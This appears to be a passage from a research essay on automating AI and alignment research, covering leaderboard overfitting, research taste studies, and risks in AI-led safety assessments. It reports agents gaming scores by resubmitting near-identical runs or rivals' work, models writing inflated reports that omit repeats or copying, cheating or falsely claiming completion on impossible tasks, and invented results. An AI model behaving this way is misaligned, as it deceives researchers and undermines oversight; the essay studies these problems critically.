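Neither reason applies as well to agents that optimise a score directly. An agent that resubmits to gain half a point is chasing the kind of small improvement that the Ladder ignores, and agents may try stranger methods than researchers would. On Kaggle, participants submit a list of predictions, and the same list always gets the same score. In Arcadia Impact's essay run, the same submission could get a very different score the second time. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, and participants know that hidden data will decide the prize.

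Telling an agent about a hidden test may not stop it from resubmitting the same solution with different random seeds. In one programmer's personal project, Claude Fable was told that its real goal was to do well on hidden images, but its last 13 submissions differed only in their seeds.

Evidence from automated searches is also less reassuring than the evidence from people. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches in which a program adjusts a model's settings to improve a validation score. About 40% of them showed some degree of overtuning, meaning that the search moved to settings that were actually worse than some it had already found.

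Still, the August agents' best methods improved on hidden benchmarks for all ten failures, so their gains weren't just adaptation to the test questions. Agents would probably overfit only mildly, as Kaggle's participants did, if they had a fixed scoring rule and 10,000 or more examples. But when there are only a few hundred questions, or a judge gives the same text different scores, small differences at the top of a leaderboard are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

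### Logs that people struggle to read

A researcher who read everything the agents did would notice dozens of near-identical submissions, but few people can read a whole run. Arcadia Impact found that agents' language becomes harder to follow as a run goes on, until even the title of a submission is a string of private abbreviations. In April, Wen and colleagues found the agents' ideas quicker to understand than to invent, but understanding a few winning methods takes much less reading than finding out how agents spent their time across hundreds of submissions.

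Researchers also tend to find what they expect. In the concept-learning run, the researcher knew the task well, believed that the agents had behaved, and missed the re-running. The researcher had written off the second essay run entirely, but check-ins revealed some periods of real work, including one in which an agent collected and analysed posts from an online forum. Handing the logs to an AI model doesn't necessarily help, because a researcher with a firm impression is likely to ask the model to look for evidence that supports it.

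Some mistakes are hard to notice because a person would be unlikely to make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the purpose of a safety test in a file name visible to the tested model. The model might then behave well only because the file name shows that it is being tested. A reviewer who checks for the usual human errors could easily overlook the file name.

### Which safeguards help

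Rerunning the top methods is probably the best use of extra processor time. In the August study, each method took about 30 minutes to train, so 150 methods took about 75 hours of processor time. Running the top ten five more times each would take another 25 hours. If the researchers then picked the method with the highest average, its score would still include a little luck. With a standard deviation of 2 points per run, the top scorer among ten equally good methods would look about 1.4 points better than it was. The researchers should therefore report a score from one more set of runs, made after the choice.

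A leaderboard could also rank each method by the average of all its runs instead of its best run. Re-running a method would then make its score more accurate, and agents would have much less reason to repeat runs in the hope of a lucky score. They could still present near-copies as new methods, as in the concept-learning run, so the system would need to group similar submissions.

Limiting submissions reduces score inflation less than might be expected, because the best score rises slowly with the number of attempts. Cutting 200 re-runs to 20 only lowers the expected inflation from 5.5 points to 3.7, and ten re-runs still give 3.1. In the April study, Wen and colleagues likewise found that only a very strict limit suppressed gaming. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still gamed the score. A strict limit forces an agent to choose between a re-run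 and a new idea, but it also gives up much of the volume that was supposed to make up for weak judgement.

A hidden test works only while nobody acts on its results. Arcadia Impact's agents couldn't see the held-out data, but they could see their scores on it, and so could optimise for them. Researchers can do the same. Chen and colleagues had used their hidden benchmark to choose among methods, so they count the Petri audit as the real test. The hidden data must also differ enough from the visible data. In the April study, some of the shortcuts that agents found in mathematics and code also worked on test sets that Wen and colleagues had built to be different. The team now recommends testing methods on entirely new datasets.

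Freezing a method's description before its results are known addresses a different problem, which is that an agent could invent a new rationale after seeing the score. In the August study, the system locked the short paper describing each method before training, and a monitor rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper or if the paper left out an important detail. Hardt considers it too restrictive to make researchers specify a whole study in advance, because they need to learn from results as they go. The August system avoids this objection by fixing only one experiment at a time. An agent can still re-run a method by submitting the same paper twice, but the written descriptions make duplicates easier to find.

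Check-ins revealed behaviour that the researchers had missed, and they take little effort. However, an agent can lie in its answers, and asking how it would behave without a competition may hint at the answer the researchers want. The record of the agent's submissions is stronger evidence. In the essay run, a simple program that counts near-identical submissions would have exposed the problem without asking the agents anything.

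Restarting an agent may help for a while. The agent that collected forum posts had just restarted with no memory of the conversation and had stopped resubmitting its rivals' work. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

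## How well people and models pick winning ideas in advance

Someone who could tell in advance which idea would work would need few experiments and would have few noisy scores to interpret. The value of judgement therefore depends on how often people or models pick the better idea. Researchers have studied this among medicinal chemists for two decades, and more recently in AI research.

### How far medicinal chemists agree

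Medicinal chemists often review lists of compounds and reject those they wouldn't pursue. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) examined whether different chemists reject the same compounds. Thirteen chemists each reviewed 2,000 compounds, 250 of which appeared on every list. According to *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules*, a second chemist rejected only 24% of the compounds that the first had rejected.

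Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, showed 19 chemists about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs, and asked which ones they would develop. Individual chemists accepted between 7% and 97% of them. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, mostly to reject them. If each chemist had accepted fragments at random at the average rate of 45%, about 3% of fragments would have reached that level of agreement.

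On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two chemists' choices scored 0.28 on average. When a chemist saw some of the same fragments again in a later batch, the chemist's old and new choices scored only 0.52. This inconsistency limits how good an individual's judgement can be, because if a chemist makes opposite choices about the same fragment, one of them must be wrong.

The chemists had little insight into how they chose. They named about eight properties that mattered to them, but a statistical model could usually predict their choices from one or two. One chemist didn't mention size, although it was the best predictor of that chemist's choices. Lowe (2015), a medicinal chemist, thinks that chemists disagree largely because they have had bad results with different classes of compound and learned to avoid them.

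Low agreement among chemists doesn't necessarily mean they lack expertise. Kutchukian and colleagues point out that several molecules can become drugs for the same target, and a chemist may sensibly prefer one that suits their own skills. Chemists also agree more on narrower questions. In one earlier study, the squared correlation between their estimates of how hard a compound would be to make ranged from 0.73 to 0.84.

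Disagreement can even be useful if the chemists make different errors. Suppose each chemist's judgement has a predictive validity (ρ) of 0.3, and any two chemists' judgements correlate at 0.3. The average of five chemists' ratings would then have a ρ of 0.45.

Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, tried to pool chemists' judgement in this way. They asked 35 chemists at Novartis to choose between pairs of molecules and collected more than 5,000 answers. In two trial rounds, agreement between chemists was 0.40 and 0.32 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The chemists' agreement with their own answers was about 0.6.

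A neural network trained on the answers predicted the chemists' preferences moderately well. It scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it was still improving with more data. It gave higher scores to molecules with ring structures that are common in existing drugs, and lower scores to those with long, flexible chains. Its scores correlated only weakly with standard formulas for judging molecules, so it had probably learned something that the formulas don't measure.

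But the network learned which molecules chemists prefer, and those may not be the ones that work. Its training data contained no information about which molecules later succeeded, so it would also have learned any mistakes the chemists share. When Choung and colleagues used the network to design new molecules, they found it useful to limit the search or stop it before the scores became extreme.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

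Judgements are easier to compare with results in AI research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. Each pair came from a single paper that had tested both methods under the same conditions on at least three benchmarks. The task was to read descriptions of the two methods, without their results, and predict which had won on more benchmarks.

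The researchers recruited 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP), five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. They competed against a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and that could look up older papers.

| Who predicted | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 published NLP pairs | 48.9% |
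| Best expert on each topic | The same 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | The same 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system | 1,585 published pairs from several fields | 77.0% |
| Trained system | 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The experts showed no detectable skill. The best experts' score of 60% doesn't show skill either, because the researchers picked them by their scores on these same pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs each, the best of them would score 69% on average. The experts' votes matched their group's majority 75% of the time, but random votes would match it 69% of the time, since each person's vote counts towards the majority.

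With only 45 pairs, random guessing would score between about 35% and 65% in most trials, so this test doesn't firmly establish that the system beats experts. The result on 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that the system has some skill. The experts' task was also harder than many real decisions, because both methods were already good enough to appear in a published comparison, so researchers might still be good at rejecting hopeless ideas.

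Models without the special training scored close to 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. This probably understates the models' ability, because the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as wrong if the model changed its answer. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under that rule.

The test on unpublished ideas is the closest to what an automated researcher would need to do. It used 35 ideas for prompting language models, about half from experts and half from a language model. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system had to predict whether each idea would beat its baseline, and was right on 21 of the 33 that didn't tie. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak.

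Under the normal model used earlier for drug screening, we can convert accuracy on pairs into predictive validity:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

| Accuracy on random pairs | Equivalent ρ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 65% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 77% | 0.75 |

Someone who picks the better idea only 60% of the time therefore has a ρ of about 0.3. In the earlier calculation, even that was enough to avoid about five in six experiments. Real studies often leave out pairs that are nearly tied, so estimates of ρ based on their accuracy figures are somewhat too high.

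In TASTE, the test of judgement about AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs before discussing them. The formula gives the same rate of agreement for two researchers who each have a ρ of 0.3 and make unrelated errors. The low agreement is therefore compatible with researchers having weak but useful taste, or almost none.

Discussion helped, partly because some researchers had misread a proposal the first time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. It reached 77% on the final 92 pairs, which had clearly different scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, and most models were close to chance. But nobody has carried out the proposals, so TASTE can't show whether the researchers or the models were right.

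### Good ideas on paper

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* shows how misleading a judgement on paper can be. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated language models' research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups, and reviewers rated the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how much the ratings changed:

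| Rating | Models' ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the ideas were carried out, the models' ideas scored higher on effectiveness than the experts' (6.0 against 4.8). Afterwards they scored lower (4.1 against 4.8), but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

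Selection may explain part of the larger fall. The language model generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, and a program removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts' ideas did not go through a tournament. Picking the best-looking ideas from a large pool favours those that look better than they are.

Models that judge ideas may fail to reject unsound ones. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 proposals rebuilt from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using reviewers' soundness scores as the standard. The models leaned strongly towards approving the proposals. An agent that writes thousands of ideas and uses a model to choose among them could therefore waste many experiments on plausible but unsound ones.

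### Agents ranking their own experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether agents know which of their own ideas are best. Six models each read seven recent NLP papers and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team. They forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and produced results for 412.

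Three model auditors judged 194 of the experiments, or 47%, to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that model reviewers considered non-obvious. The agents were therefore fairly good at proposing worthwhile experiments, though most of these were predictable next steps.

The agents were less good at choosing among the experiments they had written. An agent's top choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, which corresponds to a ρ of a little over 0.4 in the normal model. But taking the experiment the agent had written first worked about as well; the top choice was ahead by three percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

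Agents tended to write obvious experiments first and then rank their list in roughly the order they had written it. They also favoured experiments likely to pass, and so did the auditors, because a pass usually gave clearer evidence. Two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. Part of the 38% may therefore reflect a shared preference for safe, obvious experiments.

The agents' forecasts were somewhat informative. Kanke scored them by the average squared error of their probabilities, where lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while someone who knew only how often experiments on the other papers had passed would have scored 0.240. However, a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well as the agent that had researched and designed the experiments.

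The study had no human baseline. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, and they might have thought harder about the ranking if it had decided how to spend a budget. But even a perfect ranking would have saved at most $12, because proposing and running five experiments cost an agent working alone about $15 in total. For experiments this small, it makes sense to run all five.

### Matching what a field goes on to do

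Another way to measure taste is to check whether models propose what researchers later pursue, since a published paper shows what researchers thought worth doing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

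A language model summarised each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether a proposal matched a paper on each of these. Rare matches, such as a shared research plan, counted for more than common ones. As a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another in the same way.

The proposals reached 26% of the human level in the literature they cited, but only 18% in their ideas. The models' proposals often addressed the same problems as the researchers' work, for the same reasons, but rarely took the same approach. For example, one paper reduced data transfers by retraining part of a network, while a model's proposal left the network unchanged and tried to predict which data the network would need.

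Writing more proposals helped only a little. The researchers expanded two models' sets of proposals from 300 per area to the size of the field's own output, making them 3.8 to 17 times larger. The match rate rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. These models never saw an experimental result, so the finding applies less to agents that change direction as they learn.

The human level is also hard to match because people who published in mid-2026 had read papers from early 2026, which the models couldn't search, and had talked to one another. The six models were mostly small or inexpensive, so stronger models might do better.

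A more basic objection is that matching a community's ideas may measure conformity. A dull but fashionable proposal could score well, while a brilliant one would score nothing if nobody else had thought of it. The study contains evidence for this. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got the highest rating of the six models, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

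Those ratings come from a blinded review in which 11 people assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers. Half the proposals had a counterpart among the papers and half had none. If the models had been finding good directions that people had overlooked, the unmatched proposals should have done well:

| Reviewers' rating (0–100) | Matched proposals | Unmatched proposals | All human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
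| Overall | 39.2 | 37.9 | 49.5 |
| Feasibility | 66.1 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Expected success | 54.2 | 46.6 | 70.7 |

Unmatched proposals scored lower than matched ones on expected success but nearly the same overall. Zhong and colleagues conclude that low matching reflects poor taste rather than different preferences. The review provides some support for this for the average proposal, but it doesn't justify using matching to rank models. A search also needs only a few excellent ideas, and an average can hide them.

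The reviewers were also only predicting success, and experts had done no better than chance at a similar task. The blinding was incomplete, since reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. The comparison also favours the papers, because their ideas had usually held up in experiments before publication. Carrying out a sample of unmatched proposals would be a better test.

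### How many experiments judgement saves

Two recent studies measured how much computing time judgement saves. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a selection step to a research agent. Before each experiment, the agent wrote 15 candidate solutions instead of one. A language model that could see the results of earlier experiments compared the candidates in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner.

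The researchers tested this on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one graphics processor for each attempt. A score of 1 meant matching the best published result:

| How the agent chose among the 15 candidates | Average score after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning alone | 0.711 |
| By reasoning after short pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all 15, with only the winner's time counted | 0.748 |

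Reasoning alone captured about 40% of the gain available from running every candidate, and pilot experiments captured about 70%. Both methods reached the random version's final score after roughly 15 hours, saving nearly two fifths of the computing time. This saving is much smaller than the five experiments in six that the simple calculation suggested. One likely reason is that an agent choosing at random still learns from each result and builds on its best solution, so a bad choice wastes only one step.

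The improvement came from choosing among candidates before committing resources to them, not from a more capable judge, since the same language model wrote and judged the candidates. In separate tests on pairs of past solutions, three frontier models picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time, and combining their reasoning raised this to 69%. GPT-5 with five minutes of pilot experiments was 79% accurate. Four hours of experiments raised this only to 84%, so five minutes gave most of the benefit.

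*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and human experts designed experiments for eight AI research tasks. The same coding agent carried out all the experiments, so programming skill mattered less. Each model or expert had 40 hours on one graphics processor. The study measured taste by the computing time needed to reach a given score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

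Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match an expert's 40. The comparison was fairly strict, because at least two experts from a group of 24 attempted each task and the best attempt became the baseline. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

This result challenges the premise that agents have weak research taste and need to run many experiments to make up for it. On these tasks, the best agent used fewer experimental hours than the experts. The leading models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, though their final scores improved much more slowly.

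Agents' rankings were barely useful in *rTaste*. The results of *TasteVal* may look different because its agents could see the result of each experiment before designing the next and had a reliable score to guide them. Agents may be much better at learning from results than at predicting them.

When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, the multiplier fell by about half for both models they tested. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is plausible, because the models had to build their own tests and the weaker model's tests often predicted the true score poorly. Many alignment problems also lack a reliable score.

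The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human runs among the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical experiments, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Developers can easily write this kind of judgement into a procedure, so they needn't wait for models to acquire it.

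The multiplier also shows how little a model can achieve by running many experiments without taste. OpenAI's older model o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so an expert was estimated to need about three hours to match what o1 reached in 40. Older models often made little progress after their first solution and spent the remaining time adjusting its settings, so we can't infer that o1 would catch up with the expert if it had 14 times as long.

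### Learning judgement from experiment logs

Mass experiments produce a record of what worked and what failed. If models can learn judgement from such records, each large search could make the next one smaller. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, which ranged from training small language models to making a model run faster. The experiments had used about 172,000 GPU hours.

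The researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each proposed change would help. Its predicted ranking correlated with the true one at 0.51 on average, rising to 0.77 when its prompt included records of earlier experiments from the same setting. If these figures behave like ρ, choosing the model's top-ranked idea from 16 with the records is as good as choosing its top-ranked idea from about 175 without them.

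Records from other settings also helped, but less: they raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in five settings that involved training language models from scratch. Prediction here required understanding why a change had worked. A simple statistical method predicted that a new optimiser would help in one setting because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The optimiser hurt instead, because the starting recipe already included one of that type. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly, even without the records.

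Better predictions led to better searches. In one setting, an agent could choose 24 experiments over several rounds. Its best result improved on the baseline by 16% more when it started with records from the same setting, and by 12% more with records from other settings. Past results also improved predictions more than extra reasoning did. With Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning effort, the correlation in that setting was 0.61. Maximum effort raised it to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

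Models can also learn from published results. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model on thousands of pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It then picked the better idea 77% of the time, compared with 61% for the much larger GPT-5, which had no such training. Published results leave out most failures, but an agent's log includes them, so it could be better for training models to decide what not to try.

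If these results hold more widely, mass experimentation and judgement complement each other, because experiments improve judgement and judgement makes the next experiments more productive. But a developer could use a model given thousands of past results, rather than a researcher, to choose the next experiment. The developer would first have to pay for those results, and the experiments that Wang and colleagues used took an average of 65 processor-hours each. Past results are therefore most valuable for this purpose when they already exist from other work.

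Alignment research now has suitable logs, because the August searches produced written descriptions and scores for about 1,600 methods. A model could learn from these which methods tend to reduce deception or sycophancy, but its predictions would be only as reliable as the scores. For example, a model trained on an uncorrected log of the April experiment would learn to recommend the agents' shortcuts on mathematics and code.

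## Harder cases: invention, open questions and failures too risky to test

A log of past experiments helps a model most when the next idea resembles one already tried. Some alignment problems may need a method unlike any in the log. Others have no score that separates good results from bad ones, and for some the only conclusive test would be too dangerous to run.

### Inventing a training method

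Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently published. In many kinds of training, a language model learns only whether its answer was right, which teaches it little if it nearly always fails. SDPO also shows the model feedback on its failed attempt, such as an error message. According to *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, a paper that uses SDPO, the model with the feedback then acts as the teacher, and the model without it learns to match the teacher's prediction of each next word.

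*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. At the August study's rate of half an hour per method, 3,000 hours would allow 6,000 attempts, though experiments on this task may well have taken longer.

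On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains made outside the task's rules. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Epoch put Fable 5's share of SDPO's gain at 2%, and Owen and Bye say its technique failed to improve performance.

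Both models wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated near-identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also described their mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Someone therefore had to check every result, which reduces the savings from automated experiments.

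Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. It did not acknowledge the copying, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Neither model matched the published score, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper.

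So inventing the method was only part of the difficulty. A model that can't get a good method to work will discard it, as Fable 5.1 did, and a large search will then miss good methods. If agents implement only one good idea in three well enough for its value to show, they need three good ideas, on average, for each success. Spending longer on each idea may be a better use of the budget than trying more ideas.

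The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Epoch chose SDPO after it had succeeded. Many researchers who tried to beat the same baseline would presumably have failed too. A fairer test would give the same budget to researchers who hadn't read the paper. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic can build, because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

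Fable 5 did much better on a narrower problem. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the model beat the best known solution for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one processor. That task has a precise goal, and earlier work on it had left some easy improvements to find. Small gains can add up there, whereas a method like SDPO may bring no gain until most of its parts work together.

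### Two research questions without a score

Epoch's models had a number to improve, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the agents' work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble the data it can handle.

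Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, web access and processors for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing servers. They also reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer prose. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

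The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, whose essay on automation appeared earlier, reviewed the personas paper and thought the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen reviewed the other. Both reviewers found the data poorly chosen, the contribution small and the writing very hard to follow. Nguyen also objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

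According to the logs, the personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time building a thorough case for a negative result. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tried it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when it failed. If a test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that gives up after one failure will discard 70% of its good ideas. Noise therefore probably led these agents to discard good methods, starting with the best, rather than to promote bad ones as it does on a leaderboard.

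A copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts over about fifteen rounds. It never accepted one, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably have changed little. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days but, like the earlier agents, ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

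A developer could instead run a hundred agents on the same question and keep the best paper, but that requires a reviewer who can recognise it. The model reviewer might be able to, but both papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. They could study only two papers because each human review took days. Suppose one paper in 50 is good and an expert needs two days to assess each. The expert would need about 100 working days to find a good one, and might have answered the question in that time.

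Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approaches, and some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Conference reviewing is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second round of review would reject about half of the accepted papers. But the scores here were far from borderline, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews. More seriously, the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results.

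The work had some value. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The personas agent also found that training a model on a misaligned style alone did not make it misbehave more broadly. Unlike the models in Epoch's test, the agents reported their failures honestly, possibly because they had no numerical score to inflate.

### Mistakes that survive review

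Nguyen could see the faulty inference because he had spent months on the same question. Bowkis and colleagues discuss research where even experts would miss the mistake. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers assess the next. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent is trying to help.

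Their argument starts from human judgement that errs consistently in one direction. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. An agent trained on the ratings of people who share a false belief will learn to produce work that agrees with it, and reviewers who hold the same belief will approve that work.

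Training on approval also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose an agent's papers contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose too that training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it:

| Errors | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle | 10 | 9 |
| Caught by reviewers | 10 | 1.8 |
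| Missed by reviewers | 10 | 8.2 |

The number of errors reviewers find falls by 82%, but the number they miss falls by only 18%. The papers have improved, so this kind of selection isn't harmful in itself, but reviewers may become less careful because they find so little wrong. Training would do direct harm if it also taught agents to make wrong conclusions more persuasive, because that would add to the subtle errors.

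There is some evidence that models mislead their users when they can't do a task. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These cases were easy to identify because the testers knew that no honest solution existed. The tests don't measure how often agents make mistakes that nobody can identify.

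Researchers could estimate part of that number. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a body of research while another team looks for them with AI assistance. This would show which kinds of error get through and which review procedures help. Deliberate errors may differ from natural ones, though, and the experiment can include only errors that someone thought of.

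### Why more studies may add little evidence

In most fields, repeated studies correct a mistaken one. This works poorly if the studies are wrong for the same reason. Suppose n results each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is:

σ² × [r + (1 − r) / n]

As n grows, the second term disappears, but the first stays the same. The variance can never fall below r times the variance of a single result. We can also express this as the number of independent results that would be equally informative, n / [1 + (n − 1)r]:

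| Correlation between errors | 10 studies are worth | 100 studies are worth | 1,000 studies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the correlation between studies is 0.3, going from ten studies to 1,000 adds less information than one more independent study would. Agents can produce the 1,000 studies, so a safety assessment could cite all of them and provide little more evidence than three independent studies.

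Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how models acquire their personas. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% estimate that a model is scheming, and each study always gives a reassuring result if the model isn't scheming and does so half the time if it is. Ten independent reassuring studies reduce the estimate to about 1 in 4,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the studies share a wrong theory, in which case they would all be reassuring regardless, the estimate is about 2.5%, 100 times as high. No number of further studies based on the theory could bring it below 2.4%. A single study that tested the theory itself would be far more useful than more of these.

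Errors can correlate because the agents share weights and training, because studies use the same methods, or because reviewers have the same biases. Some correlations are easy to find, such as those between two papers that use the same technique. Others involve whole groups of papers and don't show up in pairwise comparisons. A developer could simplify the assessment by basing it on a few key studies, but would then depend on the judgement of whoever chose them.

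Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, put this objection to Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who is optimistic about automation. Pfau argued that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field run by copies of one model would lose this protection. Leike agreed that the problem deserves attention, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. When they notice a shared error, they can change the agents' instructions. This is a good answer for errors that people notice, but Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about errors that people miss.

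Nobody has measured how strongly agents' research errors correlate. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent misreported or invented a result, and the coordinating agent caught all five. Copies of a model can therefore catch some of each other's mistakes, at least when the task is to compare a claim with the data.

Pfau and Leike also disagree about how much small decisions matter. Pfau pointed out that even routine coding involves too many judgements for anyone to check, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike thinks most of them make little difference. Both could be right about the rejected papers. Most of the agents' decisions were probably harmless, but their early choice of small, artificial datasets undermined everything that followed.

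### Outcomes too dangerous to observe

People usually discover a shared error when they use the result and it fails. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute argues that alignment researchers may not be able to wait for that, and calls some tasks "unsafe to verify". The more directly a test measures the outcome that matters, the more dangerous it tends to be. For example, giving a new drug to patients is very informative, but a patient may die if the drug is bad. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may be misleading.

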